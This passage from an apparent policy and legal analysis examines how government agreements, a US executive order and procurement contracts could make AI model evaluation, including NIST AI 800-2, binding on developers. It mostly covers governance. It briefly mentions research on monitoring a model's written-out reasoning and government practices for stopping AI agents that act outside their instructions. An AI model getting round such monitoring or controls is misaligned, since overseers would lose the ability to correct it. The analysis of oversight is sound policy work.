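The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), published in December, is the only one of the five with a passage on giving the institute access to models. Its security section provides for the company to give the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models". The text does not mention access before release. A court would struggle to interpret the phrase, because "priority" could mean earlier than the public or earlier than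 other testers, and "technical access" could mean the ordinary paid service or a version without safeguards.

The general terms of this memorandum are also more detailed. It lasts for 36 months from the last signature, creates no financial commitments and gives Google no advantage in future government purchasing. The parties describe it as "voluntary, not legally binding". After *Rose and Frank*, that wording would almost certainly defeat a claim that Google had failed to provide a model, even though parties sometimes set a fixed term because they want to be held to it. The memorandum also requires both parties to handle shared data in line with privacy law, which binds them regardless of the memorandum.

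The institute (AISI) signed a separate research MOU with the company at the same time. AISI's announcement, *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, mentions shared data, joint publications and research on monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. It does not include the text of the research MOU either.

The newest memorandum, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and ElevenLabs on AI opportunities* (2026), is with a company that makes artificial voices. It continues a partnership that includes controlled studies of whether people can detect AI-generated speech. This research is useful but unrelated to testing models before release. The memorandum ends with the same statement that it is not binding.

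The words "without prejudice" in these memoranda mean that any separate binding agreement still applies, so some promises between Britain and these companies may be enforceable. The institute had already been working with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and someone probably signed confidentiality terms before it received an unreleased model. The memoranda do not show what those terms are.

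Australia's April 2026 memorandum with Anthropic similarly "is not intended to have legal effect" (Australian Government, 2026). It provides for technical exchanges with the country's AI Safety Institute. The parties may make separate arrangements for specific work, but the memorandum does not commit them to do so.

### Access, method and release

A developer that "agrees to government testing" may be promising to give the government access, to follow a testing method, or to delay or change a release because of the result. It can make any one of these promises without the others.

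| Agreement | Access to models | Testing method | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| US centre with OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024 | Framework for access before and after release | Joint research on methods | Suggestions for improvement |
| US centre with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, 2026 | Evaluation before and after release | None announced | Voluntary improvements |
| UK with Google DeepMind | "Priority technical access", not binding | None | None |
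| UK with Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere and ElevenLabs | No promise of access for the institute's testers | None | None |
| Australia with Anthropic | Technical exchanges only | None | None |

The gap in the "testing method" column matters for evaluation guidance because the parties to an access agreement could make AI 800-2 binding through incorporation by reference. This means making an outside document part of a contract by naming it instead of copying it. No published memorandum incorporates AI 800-2 this way, and NIST's announcements do not mention doing so.

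A clause requiring tests to follow AI 800-2 might also bind mainly the government, because the government does the testing under an access agreement. To bind the developer, the clause would have to cover the developer's own tests or the help it gives the government's testers, such as supplying a version of the model without safeguards and documenting its settings.

Where AI 800-2 advises evaluators to "consider" reporting something, a contract that merely incorporates the guidance would oblige the developer only to consider it. A developer that briefly considered reporting and decided against it could plausibly claim to have complied. The drafters would need to choose the practices they want to require and write "must" in the contract itself.

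Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer with the bare score of 62 per cent, had signed an MOU stating that it "intends to provide" the US centre with major new models before release. It could skip the test and release the model anyway, and the centre would have no legal claim.

If a binding contract gave the centre 20 working days with the model, Larkfield would breach it by releasing the model on day five. But Larkfield could release the model after the 20 days even if the centre had measured 70 per cent, which is above Larkfield's own threshold of 65 per cent for stronger safeguards. If the agreement were a CRADA, the centre might also have to keep some or all of its findings confidential, in which case the public would see only Larkfield's own figure of 62 per cent.

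To change this outcome, the contract would need a clause on release. The clause might require Larkfield to add the stronger safeguards "if the result reaches 65 per cent". That wording is ambiguous because the 95 per cent confidence interval around Larkfield's score runs from about 55 to 69. Larkfield can release the model as it is if "the result" means the score, but has to add the safeguards if it means the upper end of the interval. The drafters would also have to decide whose test counts when Larkfield gets 62 and the centre gets 70.

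Normally, only Larkfield and the centre could enforce their agreement. A customer who relied on Larkfield's report, or a person harmed with the model's help, could not usually sue Larkfield for breaking it. If the centre chose not to act, for example because it wanted access to the next model, the breach would probably have no consequences.

### When a developer withholds a model

A developer that withdraws from a non-binding MOU breaks no law. The consequences of withdrawing from a contract depend on its terms. CRADAs usually let either party leave after a short notice period, but the duty to protect confidential information continues afterward. A developer could therefore lawfully end its cooperation before its next release, unless the agreement committed it for a fixed period.

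Events in September 2026 showed that the British institute's access to new models had little protection. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, for testing. The company described the model as available only to certain American organisations. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them.

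The Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from the UK institute, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). A senior US official justified the request to Politico by saying "they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In public, the British government stressed that the institute was still working closely with the US government and both companies.

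None of these reports mentions a legal claim by Britain, and the memoranda would not have supported one. Anthropic and OpenAI did not promise in their memoranda to provide models for testing, so withholding a model would not have breached those memoranda even if they had been binding. Google DeepMind did make that promise in its memorandum, but the reports do not name it among the companies that received the request.

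In October the White House reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that American developers can again share models with the institute before release without coming into conflict with the administration. The reversal did not give the institute the right to require them to do so.

A binding contract would have strengthened Britain's position, but perhaps not by much. A request from the White House would not normally excuse a company from performing a contract, but a legal prohibition might. Business Standard reports that the US government blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. If Washington had turned its September request into a similar ban, a British court would probably not have ordered an American company to break American law. A foreign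 institute that wants reliable access therefore needs the consent of both the developer and the developer's government.

### Whether reputation can replace a contract

Defenders of voluntary agreements can reasonably argue that developers have reasons to cooperate that don't depend on courts. Developers release models every few months and deal with the same officials each time. They get free expert testing, including from people with access to classified information about weapons and cyberattacks. A company that withholds a model also attracts bad publicity. Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 made the news within days, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee.

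The companies' behaviour gives this argument some support. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their American agreements in 2026, though they could presumably have let them lapse. Anthropic did so while in litigation with the US government over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, Tom's Hardware reports. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI was among the companies that spoke to officials about preserving the centre's power. A company that regarded the tests as a burden would have little reason to do this.

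Game theory can help explain when this kind of cooperation lasts. Suppose a developer gains g by skipping one test, perhaps from an earlier launch, but loses the benefits of cooperation, b per release, on every later release. If the developer values each release at a fraction δ of the one before, the future loss is worth bδ/(1 − δ), and the developer benefits from skipping the test only if g is larger. With δ = 0.8, the gain from skipping would have to exceed four times the benefit of cooperating on one release.

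But this result assumes that the institute will refuse to work with a developer that has let it down, which is not very credible. An institute that exists to test the most capable models would lose more than the developer if it refused to test the developer's next model. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes de Zoete praising the "trusted relationships" that let the institute test a range of models. He also pointed out that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. This is a fair defence of the institute's record, though one would also expect it from the head of an institute who needed the companies' goodwill.

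The value of future cooperation can also fall suddenly. A developer that doubts whether the US centre will keep its staff or its role has less reason to make sacrifices for the relationship. The gain from releasing a model first can also exceed any benefit that a testing institute could offer. Concern for reputation is therefore likely to have the least influence on developers when early testing matters most.

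Concern for its reputation can push a company to keep a promise only if other people know what it promised. If the American agreements require 30 days of access and a developer gives five, outsiders who have only NIST's announcements cannot tell that the developer broke the agreement. Governments could fix this fairly easily by publishing the notice period, the models covered and the grounds for withdrawal, even if no court could enforce the agreement.

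The September dispute also showed that a developer may need to protect its reputation with more than one government. Anthropic and OpenAI had reason to keep the British institute's trust, but at least as much reason to stay on good terms with the White House. Anthropic appears to have followed the White House's request, although it did not publicly give that as the reason for its decision on Mythos 5.1. If so, it withheld the model from the British government to protect its standing with the White House.

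## The 2026 US framework for early government access

Each access agreement covers one developer, but Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, calls for a more general arrangement. It directs federal agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can let the government examine sufficiently capable models before release. The order does not authorize anyone to demand access to a model. Some critics regard the framework as mandatory in effect, but their claim is hard to check because the government has published neither the framework nor the test for which models are sufficiently capable.

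### What the order provides

Section 3 of the White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a test and a framework. The Pentagon acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence, and Homeland Security through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The three departments had to consult several other officials, including the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director.

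The test is a classified benchmarking process that covers only the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, which presumably means skills such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. Larkfield's score of 62 per cent on a chemical weapons benchmark would not bring its model under the order unless the model was also good at hacking.

A model that reaches a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", but the order gives no score, amount of computing power or description from which a developer could work out the threshold. The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting other officials, though the order is somewhat unclear about what the director determines. The words "such a determination" follow a clause about setting the threshold, but Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) takes them to mean deciding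 which models meet the threshold.

Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies as a covered model, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will receive the model early. The order sets no criteria for these partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives critical infrastructure companies as an example.

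Accounts differ on which release the 30 days come before. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes access before models go to the public, and Breaking Defense (2026) refers to 30 days "prior to publication". The order's wording is "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners", which Roll Call (2026) reports correctly. The difference matters when a developer releases a model in stages. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced it would give its Mythos model to selected partners to let them strengthen their defences before wider release. Under the order's text, the government would get access before the partners, and the public might wait much longer than 30 days. The text doesn't address cases where a developer releases a model to everyone at once.

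"Up to" also makes 30 days a maximum, so a developer that offered three days of access would still meet the order's terms. The order contains no rule on what happens if the tests go badly, so a developer could release a model even after officials learned something alarming about it.

### Why the order could not impose a duty

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Preclearance would require a developer to get the government's approval before releasing a model.

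The president could not have created such a requirement by order alone. An executive order is an instruction to the executive branch, and it can impose duties on private companies only where the Constitution or a statute gives the president that power. In 1952 President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court held in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gave him the power to do so.

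An executive order can go further when a statute gives the president the authority. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry. Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, and his own order cites no comparable statute. The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and Lawler introduced in November, would provide that authority.

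Trump's order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government (section 5), so section 3(c) instructs officials more than it protects companies. If an agency blocked a release because it had not been approved, the developer could not sue for breach of section 3(c). It would have to argue that no statute authorised the agency to act.

### The draft that Trump rejected in May

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, compared the two texts and noted two differences. The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, which some industry officials had wanted to cut to 14 days. It also sent the consultation directly to NIST's director, while the signed order goes through the Secretary of Commerce.

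The second change makes little practical difference, because NIST's director already works under the Secretary. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, considered the shorter period a minor win for the industry in what was "practically the same document". The government still set the standard for a covered model.

### The August framework

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final. The next day officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but unpublished. Public knowledge of its contents comes mostly from anonymous sources, especially those in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August.

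| Subject | Executive Order 14409 | Framework, according to Axios |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified cyber threshold | Closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
| Open models | No exclusion | Excluded |
| Government access | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | A 30-day review before release |
| Decision or review | NSA director makes the determination | Officials from several offices take part in the review |
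| Security | "Appropriate" protections | High-security storage, detailed access logs, limits on employees' access |
| Trusted partners | Developer and government choose together | Unclear who qualifies |

These details are less certain than they look in a table. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September reports that companies had seen a draft and sent back changes, but that officials did not let them scan or photograph the final version, so they were essentially relying on memory. As one source described the definition, the government expects companies to know when they are making a frontier model.

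The limit on employees' access could be a heavy burden for developers. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes it to mean that a developer's own staff could not freely use the model during the review. If so, a company that relies on its newest model for research could lose much of its use for a month. The sources also said that officials wanted to receive models as close to launch as possible, which would leave little time to fix a serious problem without delaying the launch.

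The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and run, and this leaves a large gap. Nolan points out that it leaves out the Chinese models that most worry US officials, such as those from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Their developers might never have submitted them to a voluntary American review anyway.

It is also unclear which companies have joined. Nolan writes that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the White House announced no agreements afterwards. In September a White House official would say only that work with industry on implementation was continuing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirms that the document was still unpublished on 10 September.

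The US centre has a smaller formal role than its experience suggests. The order does not mention it, and NIST's director is only one of the officials the lead departments consult. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) observes that assessments under the order may build on the centre's existing evaluations. That would be sensible, because the centre has already tested many models. But the order gives the determination to the NSA, and nothing disclosed since then shows how much of the testing the centre does.

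### Is the framework mandatory in effect?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Nolan that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime". The law firm Ropes & Gray calls the order "voluntary in form" but warns that the processes it sets up could lead to an expectation of compliance. Another firm, Alston & Bird, emphasises that participation is explicitly voluntary. No developer appears to have publicly refused to take part, so nobody has seen how the government would respond.

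Export controls are the best evidence for Thierer's view. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, which effectively took them off the market. It then worked with the company on security before the models became available. Other developers could see from this that the government could stop a release under existing law. They would also have trouble challenging such a decision, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute in this area, exempts most decisions under it from the usual court review of agency action.

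The timing makes this weaker evidence than it first appears. The agencies did not finish the framework until August, so the government cannot have been punishing Anthropic for refusing to join it. The power to control exports also exists independently of the framework, so a developer that handed over its model for 30 days could still face export controls afterward.

Even a small risk might still persuade a company to cooperate. Suppose taking part would cost Larkfield the equivalent of five days' revenue from a new model, while a suspension would cost it 50. Larkfield would gain by taking part if refusing raised the chance of a suspension by more than 10 percentage points (5/50). Nobody outside the government can estimate that increase with any confidence, and a cautious company may well overestimate it.

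Companies' motives for cooperating before August are unclear. Forlini reports that officials worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release. The companies may have feared the treatment Anthropic had received, or simply wanted expert testing. The White House's September request to keep new models from the British institute is clearer evidence of government pressure. Anthropic appears to have followed the request, although no report identifies a legal basis for it.

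Smaller developers worry more about losing customers. Some told Nolan that buyers may prefer "government-approved" closed models, which would hurt companies whose open models cannot enter the review. Businesses chosen as trusted partners could also get the best models before their competitors. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. These fears are plausible, but there is no public approval mark for customers to ask for and no published list of reviewed models. The exclusion could even help companies that are trying to catch up, since they would not have to go through the review.

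Ropes & Gray also expects informal pressure on companies that stay out while their competitors take part. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) already advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30-day review. This advice is ordinary prudence and does not show that refusing would hurt a developer. The informal pressure also depends on companies knowing which competitors have joined, and the secrecy makes that harder to find out.

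The last pressure is the prospect of legislation. Cooksey notes a general fear that a voluntary system will later become mandatory, and companies may cooperate now hoping to avoid a stricter law. In November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and vice chair of the government's AI task force, warned that without a framework the public trusted, Congress might write a law that "could kill the industry". His remarks, in Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*, suggest that the administration shares the industry's wish to avoid new mandates. The separate White House accord of September, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes as a light regulatory approach, suggests the same.

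On this evidence, "mandatory in effect" is too strong for the framework as a whole. It may be nearly accurate for the few developers with the most capable closed models, since they have the most to lose from export controls. A company that publishes open models, or whose models are well below the threshold, faces no such pressure because it has nothing to refuse.

### One agency and a secret standard

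In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has the information and expertise to catch a mistake, which could mean missing a dangerous model or putting a harmless one through a month of review.

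The federation proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These are laboratories, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that work for the government under long-term contracts and already have secure facilities. They take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. After consulting the NSA and CISA, NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform.

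This would probably improve the technical quality of the decisions, though it would take some extra time and money. It would do less for independence. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which would choose the assessors and already pays for much of their other work, so a laboratory might hesitate to contradict it. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill called the FRONTIER Act, wants a larger change. She told Nolan that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

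There are good reasons to keep part of the test secret. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, learning the particular questions without acquiring the general skill. A detailed set of hacking tasks might also help attackers. These reasons apply mainly to the questions, so the NSA could still publish how many times it runs each task, how it calculates uncertainty and how much help it gives the model.

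### What a classified test means for published guidance

AI 800-2 is public, so developers can read it, follow it and argue about whether they have complied. They cannot do the same with the NSA's benchmark. Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the criteria, and that the criteria will not go through public notice and comment. The order lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", but officials can share an assessment without explaining the method behind it.

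If Larkfield's next model scored just below the NSA's threshold, the company could not tell whether the NSA would go by the score or by the upper end of its confidence interval. It also could not tell whether the NSA had followed the statistical practices that NIST recommends to others.

This secrecy also limits how the test could become binding, because a developer cannot be held to a method it is unable to read. The Freedom of Information Act generally protects people from rules that an agency should have published but did not, unless they had actual notice of the terms. A court would also struggle to decide whether Larkfield had tested its model properly if neither the judge nor Larkfield's lawyers had seen the method. The main exception is a contract with a company whose staff have security clearances, since defence suppliers regularly agree to follow classified specifications.

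The NSA can also help write public guidance. On 16 October 2026 it joined CISA and the US centre, by then called CAISSI, in publishing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent acts outside its instructions. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices include giving agents only the access they need and preparing ways to stop them quickly. They are no more binding than AI 800-2, but a government buyer could already attach them to a contract, and they are specific enough that the supplier would know what it had agreed to do.

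## How government contracts can make the guidance binding

NIST cannot order a developer to follow AI 800-2, but a government agency can refuse to buy from one that doesn't. A supplier agrees to this requirement by signing the contract, so the agency needs no power to regulate the industry. The Pentagon has used this method since 2015 to make defence contractors follow a NIST security guide. Federal rules on buying AI now require some testing and some disclosure of results, but none requires a supplier to test a model as AI 800-2 recommends.

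### How a guide gets into a contract

In the United States, the process often starts with a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. OMB uses the memorandum to tell agencies what to require from suppliers, but it does not bind the suppliers themselves. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law journal article, calls such documents "intermediate instruments" because they turn broad principles into procedures that officials can carry out.

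The agency then writes the requirement into its solicitation (the document that invites companies to bid) and into the resulting contract. It usually incorporates a long technical guide by reference, as federal contracts routinely do with the government's standard clauses. For example, a telecommunications contract on AT&T's website incorporates a list of clauses "with the same force and effect as if they were given in full text".

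A contract that relies on an outside document such as AI 800-2 needs more careful drafting. It has to identify the version and the relevant parts, and turn their advice into firm requirements. A sentence saying that the agency "values" NIST's work would not bind the contractor.

If the supplier breaks the term, the agency can demand a correction, terminate the contract for default and claim its losses, such as the extra cost of a replacement. For serious misconduct, the agency can also debar the company from new federal contracts, usually for no more than three years.

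Suppose a federal health agency buys Larkfield's model under a contract with this term: "The Contractor shall report a 95 per cent confidence interval for every benchmark score, calculated in accordance with Practice 3.1 of NIST AI 800-2 (initial public draft, January 2026)." If Larkfield then reports a score of 62 per cent without an interval, it has broken the contract. In practice the agency would probably ask for the interval. It could claim little in damages unless the omission had caused it a loss, so its most useful threat would be to end the contract.

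### The precedent: NIST SP 800-171

NIST SP 800-171 is a guide to protecting sensitive but unclassified government information on contractors' own computer systems. Revision 2 contains 110 requirements, such as controlling who can log in and keeping audit records. NIST wrote the guide for agencies to use in contracts, and the Pentagon did so almost immediately, through clause 252.204-7012 of its acquisition regulation.

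| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2015 | NIST publishes SP 800-171 |
| August 2015 | An interim Pentagon rule puts the guide into the clause |
| December 2015 | The Pentagon gives contractors until 31 December 2017 to comply |
| November 2020 | Contractors must file a self-assessed score before they can win affected contracts |
| December 2024 | The rule creating a certification scheme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), takes effect |
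| 10 November 2025 | The Pentagon starts to phase CMMC into contracts, mostly with self-assessments |
| 10 November 2026 | Scheduled start of the phase in which many contracts require an outside assessor |

The clause also requires contractors to pass its terms on to subcontractors that handle the protected information. This requirement, called a flow-down, lets the Pentagon extend the terms to companies it has no direct contract with.

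The clause was legally binding from the start, but for the first few years the Pentagon mostly took contractors' word that they complied. In July 2019 its inspector general reported that audited contractors were not consistently implementing the required controls. Some had not taken fairly basic measures, such as enforcing strong passwords or using multifactor authentication. Pentagon contracting offices also had no process for checking contractors' systems before awarding contracts.

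The Pentagon responded by making compliance easier to check. Under its scoring method, a contractor starts with 110 points, loses one, three or five for most requirements it has not met, and can score as low as −203. CMMC adds outside assessors for many contracts. A contractor that scores at least 88 and has met certain critical requirements can get a conditional certificate, and then has 180 days to meet the remaining requirements.

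Widespread outside certification against SP 800-171 is scheduled to start more than eleven years after NIST published the guide. Compliance with AI 800-2 would probably be harder to certify. An assessor can usually establish whether a company requires multifactor authentication, but would need to use judgement to decide whether a benchmark suits its purpose or whether the evaluators tried hard enough to draw out a model's abilities. Some practices in AI 800-2 are much closer to SP 800-171's requirements, such as reporting confidence intervals and test settings. An assessor could easily check for these in a report, so a government buyer could most plausibly require them first.

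### What the OMB memoranda require

OMB issued two AI memoranda on 3 April 2025, M-25-21 on how agencies use AI and M-25-22 on how they buy it. A third, M-26-04, followed in December and deals with political bias and factual accuracy in language models.

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before they deploy it. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, such as diagnosing patients or deciding who receives a public benefit. An agency that cannot inspect the model can test it by querying the service and observing its answers, or by giving the vendor test data and obtaining the results. Agencies must also have someone outside the development team review their impact assessments, and must stop using any system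 that does not meet the minimum practices.

These obligations are binding, but only on the agency. M-25-21 creates no duties for the public, and it lets each agency choose its testing method. An agency could use AI 800-2 to design its tests, or it could use its own method that ignores uncertainty altogether. M-25-21 does suggest that agencies check whether a vendor has trained a model on the test data, which is good advice also found in evaluation guidance.

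M-25-22 encourages agencies to test products before buying them and to include terms on continued testing and monitoring in their contracts with suppliers. It does not make a NIST evaluation guide the standard for those tests.

M-26-04 is the most specific about what vendors must disclose. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to request four things when they buy a language model:

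- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which is a summary of how the developer built and tested the product
- resources for users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

OMB notes that model cards often include benchmark scores, but it sets no rules for calculating or presenting them. Larkfield could therefore put "62 per cent" on its model card, with no interval or test settings, and the card would still be the kind of document the agency has to request. An agency that wants more can ask for the results and methods of the vendor's bias evaluations. A chemical weapons benchmark would normally fall outside such a request, because OMB wants the extra questions to be limited to truthfulness and neutrality.

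Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticises M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The criticism of self-evaluation is largely right. An agency may run its own tests, but the memorandum does not require an outside evaluator, and experience with SP 800-171 suggests that buyers who rely on suppliers' own reports will miss a lot. Agencies have to add the new terms to existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before exercising an option to extend a contract.

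Under M-26-04, agencies should identify the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. OMB has therefore provided much of the legal mechanism that enforcing an evaluation guide would require, but has applied it to two broad principles instead.

### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys for much of the federal government, so its AI contract clause (552.239-7001) could affect a large share of suppliers. GSA published two drafts of the clause in 2026 and issued the final text on 28 September.

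The first draft, in March, would have required contracting officers to insert the clause into contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities", according to GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The second draft came closest to requiring suppliers to evaluate their models, with a duty to carry out "regular evaluation of system outputs" against verified factual sources, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). That duty was much vaguer than AI 800-2, since a supplier could have chosen its own questions, sample size and pass mark.

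GSA seems to have dropped that duty from the final text. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that GSA replaced the whole framework of "unbiased AI principles" with a single obligation to use reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. A supplier could argue that it had made reasonable efforts even if its model performed badly.

The government has kept the right to do its own testing. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* quotes a term that lets the government run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety "and other factors determined by the Government". The government can also suspend use of the model at any time, whereas the June draft tied suspension to performance problems the supplier had not fixed. The quoted terms don't commit the government to a particular testing method. If an agency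 suspended Larkfield's model because of a bare score from a single run, Larkfield could complain that NIST recommends better practice, but it would struggle to show a breach of contract.

Another term may push suppliers to evaluate their models anyway, because it gives them seven days to report a material change that increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes the model less accurate. A supplier can hardly know that such a change has happened unless it tests the model before and after an update.

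This raises the same statistical problem as Larkfield's original score. Suppose its model answers 90 per cent of an agency's 200 factual questions correctly before an update and 87 per cent afterwards. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.9 × 0.1/200 + 0.87 × 0.13/200), or about 3.2 percentage points, so the 3-point drop could easily be due to chance. AI 800-2 would help Larkfield describe that uncertainty, but the contract would still need to define how large a drop is material and how confident the supplier must be that one has occurred before it has to report it.

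The clause refers to NIST documents, but for purposes other than testing. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that the clause uses Appendix A of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to identify the work that brings a subcontractor under the flow-down terms. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) adds that the definition of an open model component follows the treatment of open-source software in NIST's SP 800-53. These references have legal effect because they help determine whom and what the clause covers. They also show that GSA's drafters were willing to borrow from a voluntary NIST framework.

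The clause has been in effect since 19 October 2026. GSA adopted it as a class deviation, which lets its contracting officers depart from the published acquisition regulation for a category of purchases. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the clause applies to new GSA solicitations, and contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule, its large catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, in an update on 6 November.

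GSA has promised a formal rulemaking with public comment, but FedScoop reported in the autumn that the agency had given no dates. Until that rulemaking takes place, GSA can rescind the deviation fairly easily. Rescinding it would not automatically remove the clause from contracts already signed, so a temporary policy could keep binding some suppliers for years.

### The agreement on USAi

The US centre is more directly involved in USAi, a GSA platform on which federal agencies can try out AI models before adopting them. In March, NIST announced in *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) that the centre would help GSA and other agencies develop methods for evaluating models in real work. The plans include guidelines for testing models before deployment and tools for measuring their performance afterwards. MeriTalk reports that the centre will also do some of the testing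 itself.

The memorandum between the centre and GSA is an agreement between two parts of the government, so it gives suppliers no duties. But if the centre writes a short testing protocol for USAi and GSA finds it useful, GSA could require companies to follow it when they apply to join the platform. NIST's announcement does not mention such a condition or include the text of the memorandum. For now, the centre's methods shape how the buyer tests a model, and the supplier can still test it differently or not at all.

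| Instrument | Whom it binds | Use of NIST or institute guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon clause 252.204-7012 | Contractors and some subcontractors | Makes SP 800-171 compulsory, for security |
| M-25-21 | Agencies | Requires testing of high-impact AI, with no named guide |
| M-25-22 | Agencies | Encourages testing and monitoring terms, with no required evaluation guide |
| M-26-04 | Agencies, which must add contract terms | Requires disclosures, with no named guide |
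| GSA clause 552.239-7001 | Contractors and some subcontractors | Uses NIST documents for definitions and scope; lets the government test |
| USAi memorandum | No suppliers | Brings in the US centre directly, with no announced duty on suppliers |

### Purchasing rules in Japan and Britain

Japan's Digital Agency issued a guideline in May 2025 for government purchases of generative AI. It calls for a chief AI officer in each ministry and provides checklists for officials preparing a tender or contract. It works rather like an OMB memorandum. Officials are expected to use the checklists, but an item binds a supplier only if it appears in the specification or contract.

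A Japanese ministry could use a contract to make the Japan AI Safety Institute's guides on evaluation and red teaming binding on a supplier. It would first have to turn the relevant passages into specific requirements, because the guides leave many choices open. A ministry can terminate a contract for breach and temporarily suspend a company from bidding, which would be serious for a firm that depends on government work.

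Britain has no close equivalent for AI evaluation. The government's AI Playbook of February 2025 advises civil servants on buying and using AI, and a procurement policy note from the same month mainly concerns suppliers that use AI to write bids or deliver services. Neither makes following the AI Security Institute's methods a general condition of selling to the government.

The British government has a similar precedent to SP 800-171. Since October 2014 it has required suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials, a certificate of basic security measures, for certain central government contracts. It could use the same approach for AI testing without an act of Parliament. The Procurement Act 2023 also lets public bodies consider a bidder's serious past breaches of contract when deciding whether to exclude it.

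### False statements and the False Claims Act

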